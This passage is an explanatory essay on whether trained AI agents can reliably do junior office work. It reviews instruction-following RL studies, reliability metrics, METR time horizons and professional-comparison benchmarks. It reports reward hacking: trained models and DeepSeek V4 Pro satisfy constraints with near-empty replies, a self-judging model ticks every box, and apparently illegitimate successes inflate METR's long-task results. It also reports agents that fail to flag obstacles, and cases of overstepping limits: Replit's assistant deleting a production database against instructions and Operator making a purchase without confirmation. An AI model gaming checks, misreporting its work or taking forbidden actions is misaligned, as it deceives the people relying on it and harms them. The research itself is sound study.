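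Both parts of the verifier contributed. Without the judge, the IFEval score reached only 74.7%. When the judge checked everything, including length and keywords, the score reached 81.7%. The judge took about 180 seconds per batch on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of the training time.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) based the reward on a checklist. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, turned each of 56,339 prompts into a list of yes-or-no requirements. A separate judge model marked which requirements a reply met, and the reward depended on the share marked as met. With the larger of two judges, the IFEval score of Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with exact rule-based checks instead raised it to 88.9%. The training prompts used IFEval's own 25 kinds of constraint, so the experiment measures how well a judge can replace a rule-based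 program but doesn't test performance on unseen kinds.

A checklist helps because averaging several yes-or-no verdicts reduces noise. A single verdict with a probability μ of "yes" has variance μ(1 − μ), which is at most 1/4. The average of K independent verdicts has variance of at most 1/(4K), or 1/32 for a list of eight. But a judge's mistakes on one reply are rarely independent. Averaging also gives partial credit, so a report that meets seven of eight requirements would earn 0.875 even if it missed the one the manager cared about.

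The score also depended on the quality of the checklist. In shorter runs with the same judge, it was 81.0% with checklists written by the untrained Command R7B, 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 86.6% with the true list of constraints.

Dash and colleagues also had one model write and judge the replies, and training updated the same weights for both jobs. After 400 steps, its IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The model could raise its reward by ticking every box, which is easier than writing better replies. With several safeguards, including practice on verdicts with known answers and a penalty for ticking boxes on failed replies, the score instead rose from 73.9% to 77.0%. This modest gain suggests that a model would struggle to build and mark its own practice tasks from a manager's comments, as Patel expected.

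| Starting model | Study | What produces the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | Pyatkin and colleagues | Code | IFBench, unseen kinds | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | Code | IFBench, unseen kinds | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | Code | IFBench, unseen kinds | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before DPO | Peng and colleagues | Code and a judge | IFEval | 68.4% | 84.5% |
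| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Peng and colleagues | Code and a judge | IFEval | 59.9% | 75.6% |
| Command R7B | Dash and colleagues | A judge with a checklist | IFEval, practised kinds | 73.9% | 85.0% |

### Full marks for an empty answer

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Explain to the supplier why we paid £40 less than they invoiced. Use exactly two sentences and include the word 'freight'." A good reply would be "We paid £40 less because your invoice added freight that our order price already included. Please send us a corrected invoice." But "Freight. Thanks." also has two sentences and the right word. A program that checks only the two constraints gives both replies full marks, and it gives a clear three-sentence explanation half marks. Short replies may well pass more often because they have fewer chances to break a rule, and training makes replies that pass more common.

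Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that frontier models can satisfy a prompt's constraints without properly answering the request. Programs checked whether replies to IFBench prompts met the constraints, and three strong language models rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantial explanation, rated 9.33. When the same request also demanded exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

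This was an extreme case of a general pattern. All the frontier models in that comparison answered well until a constraint was added, and the largest drops in quality were among the models that satisfied the most constraints. Since IFBench measures only whether responses satisfy constraints, a buyer who chose a model by its IFBench score could end up with one that answers requests badly.

Satisfying constraints is hard and may unavoidably lower the quality of answers somewhat, so these results alone don't show that training caused the loss. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared versions of OLMo 3, a family of openly published models, from before and after its RLVR stage. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The RLVR stage also included other kinds of task, which might have contributed.

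Their own training runs isolate the cause better. They used Pyatkin and colleagues' data and method to train Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, training the Qwen3 models both with and without written reasoning. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The smallest model's replies shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, one trained model replied only "config".

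Ratings fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the original model had already satisfied the constraint. Training made the models worse at following the constraint and answering the prompt at the same time, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

A manager would spot "Freight. Thanks." at a glance, but the same failure would be harder to notice in a reconciliation. If the verifier checks that every row gives a reason, an agent can pass by writing "amounts differ" 12 times, and the spreadsheet will look complete until somebody tries to use it.

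### Putting the request back into the reward

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, the replies that best suit a request with constraints are those that maximise

p(constraints | reply, request) × p(reply | request)

The first factor is high when the reply meets the constraints, and the programs are a proxy for it. The second factor is high when the reply is a likely response to the request without the constraints, and the usual reward omits it.

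Their remedy, CALIF, estimates the second factor with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Given only the request, the frozen copy assigns a probability to each token of a reply, and CALIF averages the logarithms of these probabilities. An average of −1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% per token, which is normal for ordinary prose. An average of −5 corresponds to less than 1%, which means the reply is very odd for that request.

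Simply rewarding high likelihood fails because repetitive text is easy to predict. When the researchers tried it on the smallest model, its replies grew to 1,677 tokens of near-repetition and their quality rating fell to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on likelihood for each prompt. Before training, the original model answers the request once with its constraints and once without them. The likelihood of the constrained reply becomes the lower limit, and the likelihood of the unconstrained reply becomes the upper limit. A reply between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. A reply below the lower limit gets only the verifier's reward, and a reply above the upper limit gets no reward.

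With invented limits of −1.5 and −1.0, the replies to the supplier might score as follows:

| Reply | Average log-likelihood | Verifier alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences that explain the £40 | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| "Freight. Thanks." | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three sentences that explain the £40 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two sentences, the second repeating a stock phrase many times | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

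A bonus of only 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group. If all eight attempts in a group pass the checks and four of them also earn the bonus, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The useful replies then score +1 and the empty ones −1, the same as if half the group had passed and half had failed. The weakness, shown in the third row, is that a helpful reply with one formatting mistake still gets a lower reward than an empty one, although most managers would prefer the helpful one.

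In the same five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and raised the quality rating slightly, to 4.59. On three other tests, which grade replies against detailed written criteria, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on constraints alone beat them in only 14. Language models did much of the grading, so the ratings may share their biases, though a reply of "config" is easy to judge.

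CALIF keeps less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction that training on constraints alone produced. Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier seen a similar loss with a different remedy, in which a reward model trained on preferences also scored every reply that passed at least one check. Their Tülu model then did nearly as well as before on a test of general helpfulness, but its IFBench score was 30% instead of 44.6%. Part of the reported gain on unseen constraints therefore seems to have come from the model neglecting the request.

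### Whether reasoning gets in the way

Developers use reinforcement learning mostly to improve reasoning, and some researchers have worried that this makes models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that writing out their reasoning could lower their scores on instruction following, perhaps because it drew attention away from the constraints. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found a similar trade-off, which grew as the reasoning got longer and pushed the instruction further from the answer. The loss tended to be larger in models trained to imitate long examples of reasoning than in models trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause.

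Newer results, however, suggest that reasoning helps models follow instructions. Yoon and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. The 4-billion-parameter model met every requirement of a complex request 41.1% of the time with reasoning and 30.9% without. Both model sizes did better with reasoning on all nine measures across the three criteria-based tests. These runs compare two modes of the same model, not a model before and after training to reason, but they make it hard to argue that reasoning itself harms instruction following. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, also used reinforcement learning to improve instruction following in reasoning models while preserving their reasoning performance.

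Models do much worse when the instruction concerns the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models on instructions to reason in a particular language, format or length, and the models followed them in fewer than 25% of their reasoning traces. Firms sometimes care about procedure as well as results, for instance when an auditor wants the agent to look at the purchase order before the invoice. A single reward for the whole attempt is a crude way to teach models to follow such instructions, because one mistake penalizes all of the reasoning. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes training on small corrections instead.

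### New abilities or more frequent ones

The study that Patel put to Douglas and Bricken came from Tsinghua University. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before, or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

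pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 therefore means that the model can produce a right answer, even if it rarely does.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. First-attempt success rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model was much more reliable on problems within its reach, but it no longer solved a few that the original model had occasionally solved. Across mathematics, programming and problems with images, the original models caught up with the trained ones once both had enough attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest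 problems in one set, they found that the original model had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25.

Three of the other training algorithms they tried raised first-attempt success to between 26.8% and 28.1% and left success within 256 attempts almost unchanged. No algorithm they tried clearly raised success within 256 attempts.

Douglas replied to Patel that the experiments had probably used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than had gone into the original models, though he was not sure how much. Systems trained by reinforcement learning had learned to play Go and chess beyond human level, so the method does not rule out new knowledge. This is a fair objection to drawing a general conclusion from the experiments, and Yue and colleagues left open whether larger training runs would surpass the original model. But a language model learns nothing from a problem on which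 all its attempts fail, whereas Go programs learn from every game because one side always wins.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses that difficulty, which affects the problems that most need a new method. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model past this limit. If so, the limit comes from how researchers pose the tasks, not from reinforcement learning in general.

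Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what training changes within an answer. They had an untrained model write solutions to 120 hard competition problems and substituted the trained model's next token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Training had raised first-attempt success from 10.0% to 19.3%, and these substitutions recovered 90.5% of that gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough alone to raise its success to 13.2%.

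So the model already had most of the ability it needed, and training taught it to make a few decisions differently. The variety that training removes has some value, since the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

Instruction following seems to fit the same pattern. Before training, Peng and colleagues measured how often two models satisfied IFEval's constraints at least once in 64 attempts, and found scores over 20% higher than on the first attempt. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning could improve the models, and the gains from training were about that size or a little larger.

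An employer needs the first attempt to succeed, because 256 attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one is right. Mathematicians can check them against an answer key, but a firm with 256 versions of its March reconciliation would have to pay a person to do the work again.

Longer tasks also make it harder to distinguish a new ability from one the model now uses successfully more often. Suppose a reconciliation takes 20 steps and every one must be right. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it completes the whole job about once in a million attempts, so it would appear unable to do the job in any practical test. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time (0.9^20), and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A model that improved from 50% to 99% per step would appear to have gained a new skill, though it could already do each step half the time.

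The dispute matters more for work that a model never gets right. If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent, automating such work requires a better pretrained model, good examples to imitate or a well-planned curriculum. Loss of variety could matter even for routine work, because firms might try to catch errors by running an agent several times and looking for disagreement, which works less well if training has made every run go wrong in the same way.

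### From small models to frontier models

Most of the models trained in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A typical run by Pyatkin and colleagues took about a day on eight GPUs, and the tasks ended after one reply or a few turns of conversation. AI companies train much larger models with many kinds of reward at once, including on long tasks that use tools. A frontier model could therefore score above the 44.6% reported here on unseen constraints, and CALIF's gains and drawbacks could be larger or smaller in such a model.

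The small experiments are better evidence about incentives. A verifier that ignores the request gives an empty reply full marks whatever the model's size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers show that large models produce such replies too, but not why. To find out, outsiders would need versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, which the OLMo 3 developers provide for theirs. The companies can run that comparison themselves and add rewards for answering the request. A more capable model might also find answers that look fuller but contain less, making the problem harder for a judge to see.

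An average score is also not enough to determine whether a model is dependable. A model that scores 92% on IFEval might fail the same 8% of requests every time, and a manager could then learn which requests not to give it. Or it might fail any request occasionally, and the manager would have to check all of its work.

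## Tests of whether agents succeed every time

Suppose agent A gets 90 out of 100 kinds of task right every time and the other ten wrong every time, while agent B has a 90% chance of getting any task right. Both average 90%, but a firm can find out which kind of agent it has by setting the same task several times and seeing whether the result changes.

Researchers separate the two agents by counting success in different ways. Pass@k, the measure in the Tsinghua experiments, needs only one of k attempts to succeed. A stricter measure, pass^k, needs all of them to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

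success on all k attempts (pass^k) = p^k

Averaged over all 100 kinds of assignment, the agents score as follows:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of 5 | All 5 | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always right on 90 kinds | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B, 90% likely to be right on each | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 28% |

For delegated work, pass^k is the better measure. A firm that gives B its monthly reconciliation has a 28% chance of getting all twelve correct in a year.

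### A study of four kinds of reliability

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Princeton University. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | What this would mean for the March invoices |
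|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | The agent reaches the same result in much the same way, at a similar cost, each time |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded requests | The agent copes when the accounting system times out or the manager phrases the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (which combines the two) | The agent's stated confidence tells the reviewer where to look |
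| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent does not email suppliers, and any rule it does break is a minor one |

The study circulated as a preprint in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the preprint's consistency figures are unreliable. All 15 models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

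The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so this study used the other 26. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every request in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

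They calculate a task's outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt should score 0 but would average 0.2, because four or five of its runs often have the same result by chance.

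Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

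Tool failures and changed formats hurt most models' performance only slightly. Rewording the request hurt it more, though the effect varied a lot between models. This is odd for systems built to process language. A manager who asks for "discrepancies" in March and "mismatches" in April would expect the same standard of work.

Calibration improved noticeably. When a well-calibrated agent says it is 90% sure, it is right nine times in ten. But an agent that says "90%" about every report and is right about 90% of them doesn't help a reviewer find the bad ones. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which means higher confidence in its successes than in its failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though the most common violation across all models was charging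 or refunding the wrong amount, an error that would matter in a finance department.

Some of the missing improvement matters little to the claim about junior work, because it is in things an employer could ignore. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. A third of the consistency part depends on following the same path each time and another third on using the same resources. An auditor may care about the path, but most managers would accept a correct reconciliation that took an unusual route. Low outcome consistency is harder to dismiss. It must eventually rise if accuracy keeps rising, since an agent that is right 99% of the time can't vary much. The agents in the study had not reached that point on these tasks by mid-2026. The study used 26 tasks on one benchmark, 165 on the other and a single agent setup for each, so it can't show much about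 accounts departments.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliability varies with the length of the task. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Agents usually work much faster than people, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the agent works alone for eight hours.

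METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

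The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without background. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and says that somebody familiar with the project would be quicker. This makes the measure more relevant to junior work than their experience suggests, but its relevance is limited because the tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are easy to score automatically.

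Estimates have risen quickly. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at just over an hour. The 50% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizon for Mythos was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick cited in Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026).

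On November 20, METR published new measurements on much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

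The new tests also included work that calls for judgement, on which the models did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on which tasks and attempts are counted. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a review that found at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, so reward hacking had inflated the results for long tasks. METR also takes its human times only from people who finished the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that counting failed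 human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

Work inside a company may also be much harder than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks.

### From half the time to nearly always

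Employers need analysts whose reconciliations are right far more than half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. It would also require many runs, since an agent has to succeed about 300 times in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

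The alternative is to calculate the higher reliability from the 50% horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to do this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with length measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of the same length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

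success = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. With a T50 of 8 hours, the agent completes a one-hour task 2^(−1/8) = 92% of the time. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes. If it does 40 one-hour tasks in a week, the chance that all of them succeed is 2^(−40/8), or about 3%.

On this model, though, a longer horizon also means higher reliability on short tasks. If November's working week is 40 hours, the agent completes a one-hour task 98.3% of the time and a 35-minute task about 99% of the time, and it has an even chance of completing all 40 one-hour tasks. So the rapid growth in horizons supports Douglas's side of the argument, if the risk of failure really is constant.

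It may not be. The model implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 would be nearly four hours. METR's curve put it at just over one. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, adds a number κ that lets the risk change:

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

At κ = 1 this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls later, so the agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-risk model predicts. With a T50 of 8 hours and κ set to 0.5 as an illustration, the difference is large:

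| Length of task | Constant risk | Weibull, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.1% | 92.5% |
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 78.3% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 3.1% | 21.2% |

Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, and METR later tested that curve alongside about a dozen other methods. The Weibull curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fit about as well as METR's usual curve did. The best predictor was a version of the usual curve with the same steepness for every model. Reasonable choices of method lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. With both changes at their maximum, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of a little over two hours, and a constant risk of failure would predict two and a half hours, so the mismatch would nearly disappear.

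Short tasks give a stronger reason to doubt constant risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Under constant risk, an agent should fail a 30-minute task nearly 15 times as often as a 2-minute one when failures are rare. A lot of junior office work comes in pieces of about this length, and cutting it into smaller pieces might help much less than Ord's formula suggests.

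Occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort METR's curve. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, dropped from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now fall more steeply. For dependable routine work, those easy failures matter more than the headline figure.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a T50 of about 69 hours under constant risk, but about 4,800 hours with κ at 0.5. At the recent pace, T50 would reach 69 hours about three months after it reaches a working week, and 4,800 hours two years after. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, but it has little data in that range.

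### When failures come together

Forty one-hour tasks have a 3% chance of all succeeding only if their outcomes are independent. METR's results suggest that many are not. GPT-5 averaged 50% on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, but over a handful of runs it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm's 40 tasks were repetitions of one that the agent can do, they might all succeed.

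The firm has to find out which tasks those are, and results may differ between similar tasks. It also can't rely on repetition to catch the failures. Running agent B three times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate from 90% to 97%, but would triple the running cost. Repetition wouldn't help with a task that an agent fails in the same way every time.

The 200 invoices have both features. METR would not count them as one long task, since a manager could split them among several people. If the agent handled each invoice correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 200 would be right in only 13% of months. Getting a clean month 90% of the time would require 99.95% accuracy on each invoice. Real errors probably come in clumps, because an agent that misreads the rule on freight will misread it for every supplier that charges freight. Clumping makes clean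 months more common, but it also means more errors in the months that have any. Clumped errors are easier for a reviewer to catch, since finding one wrong freight line points to the others.

Ord's formula also treats a mistake as final, but people often notice and fix their mistakes. An agent can do the same by checking totals or reopening a document. If an agent with a T50 of 8 hours learned to catch half of its otherwise fatal mistakes, its T50 would double to 16 hours. Catching 90% would raise its T50 to 80 hours and its success rate on one-hour tasks from 92% to 99%. This is probably the best argument for more training. RLVR rewards an attempt that recovers from a mistake as much as one without mistakes, so it can teach agents to check their work.

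How far it has done so is less clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, though that was in February, several model generations ago. An agent can also correct a mistake only if the information available to it reveals the mistake. It can find a total that doesn't add up in a spreadsheet, but not a price that is out of date because two managers agreed an increase over the phone.

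### Errors that the agent does not report

The junior standard also includes reporting obstacles, which neither average success rates nor the Princeton study measures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was once it had finished, but none of their twelve metrics records whether an agent mentions an obstacle such as a missing file without being asked.

Finding what automatic scoring misses can take a lot of work. Before METR settles its results, it uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several reviewers then check them. Without this review, the illegitimate successes on the longest tasks would have been counted as finished work. A firm that relied only on automatic checks would accept such work and pay for it.

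RLVR may do little to make agents more forthcoming, because a verifier that checks only the finished report gives no credit for an honest note about what is missing. A developer could reward such notes, but would have to plant obstacles as well as discrepancies in the training environment so that the verifier had something to check the notes against.

Even when an agent reports its mistakes honestly, the report sometimes comes too late to prevent harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but a firm should not let it act alone.

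### Whether juniors do better

No comparable error rates seem to exist for junior staff. Rabanser and colleagues compared models only with one another. METR has data on people who failed its tasks, but they were experienced professionals doing unfamiliar software work under time pressure.

In analyzing its curves, METR capped an agent's success rate at 99.5%, a choice it said it had not considered carefully. It based the cap on human reliability research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. That range should not be treated as the error rate of a new analyst, whose work is not trivial, but it does show why perfection is the wrong comparison. Someone who processed 200 invoices a month and made errors at those rates, independently on each invoice, would finish without an error in only 13–37% of months, which is one reason firms have a second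 person check the work.

A fair test would give agents and new analysts the same mock accounts with planted discrepancies, and count what each missed and what each admitted to not knowing. Measuring pass^k for the analysts would be awkward. An agent can start the March accounts afresh 12 times, but an analyst would remember where the discrepancies were by the second attempt, so the researchers would have to build 12 different months of equal difficulty. Even then, the analysts would probably improve from month to month, so their later scores would reflect learning as well as consistency.

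## Comparisons of AI work with that of paid professionals

Some researchers give an agent a brief that a paid professional has already worked from, then have people compare the two pieces of work. Results vary widely between benchmarks. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals on one benchmark but matched them on only 1.7% of projects on another.

### Office tasks with a full brief

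The 39% comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which aims to sample computer-based work across the US economy. *GDPval* covers the 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished deliverable, which takes an average of about seven hours to produce.

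The published results cover 220 of these tasks. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the deliverables without knowing who made them. This takes over an hour. Each model attempts each task three times, and three graders judge every attempt. The blinding isn't perfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name in its work.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI's own models had improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. These scores are now outdated. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

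Parity on GDPval means graders like the AI's work about as much as the professional's. Both pieces might be excellent, or both might need correcting. Suppose the professional's invoice report finds 11 of the 12 discrepancies, while the agent's finds 10 but explains them better. Graders could reasonably prefer either, and GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. This kind of noise raises the score of whichever side is behind. When other professionals re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated 23% better than the human version.

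Work that lost a comparison was often still usable. In the second look at GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning the work would do harm, for example by insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if everything that won or tied was usable, at most about 18% of its work was unusable (0.61 × 0.29). An employer who wanted usable drafts would therefore have found GPT-5 much better than its 39% score suggests. But by the same arithmetic, up to about one assignment in fifty could have done real damage, which is a high rate for work that nobody checks.

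Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, which is the skill at issue. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, often because it hadn't looked at its own work. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. It then did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

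GDPval leaves out a good deal of what makes office work hard. The prompt supplies the full context, the agent gets one attempt, and nobody answers questions or sends the work back with comments. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. The March invoices would qualify only if somebody wrote the freight rule and the price rise agreed by phone into the prompt. (Graders did consider 89% of the requests well specified by the standards of real work, so the prompts are not absurdly detailed.)

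The GDPval researchers tested how much context mattered by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had difficulty working out the missing context. A junior employee given the same short request could ask the manager for these details. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than previous models at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but an agent can't ask questions on GDPval.

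### Freelance projects

The 1.7% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished deliverable. Half took more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

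Three evaluators judge whether the agent's deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, the evaluators forgive similar ones in the agent's. The majority verdict determines whether the agent passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which it does. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test from October 2026, is scored by a similar standard, whether a software project's maintainer would merge the agent's change.

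The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Most of the failures were easy to see. Evaluators marked 46% of all the agents' deliverables as poor quality and 36% as incomplete. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next.

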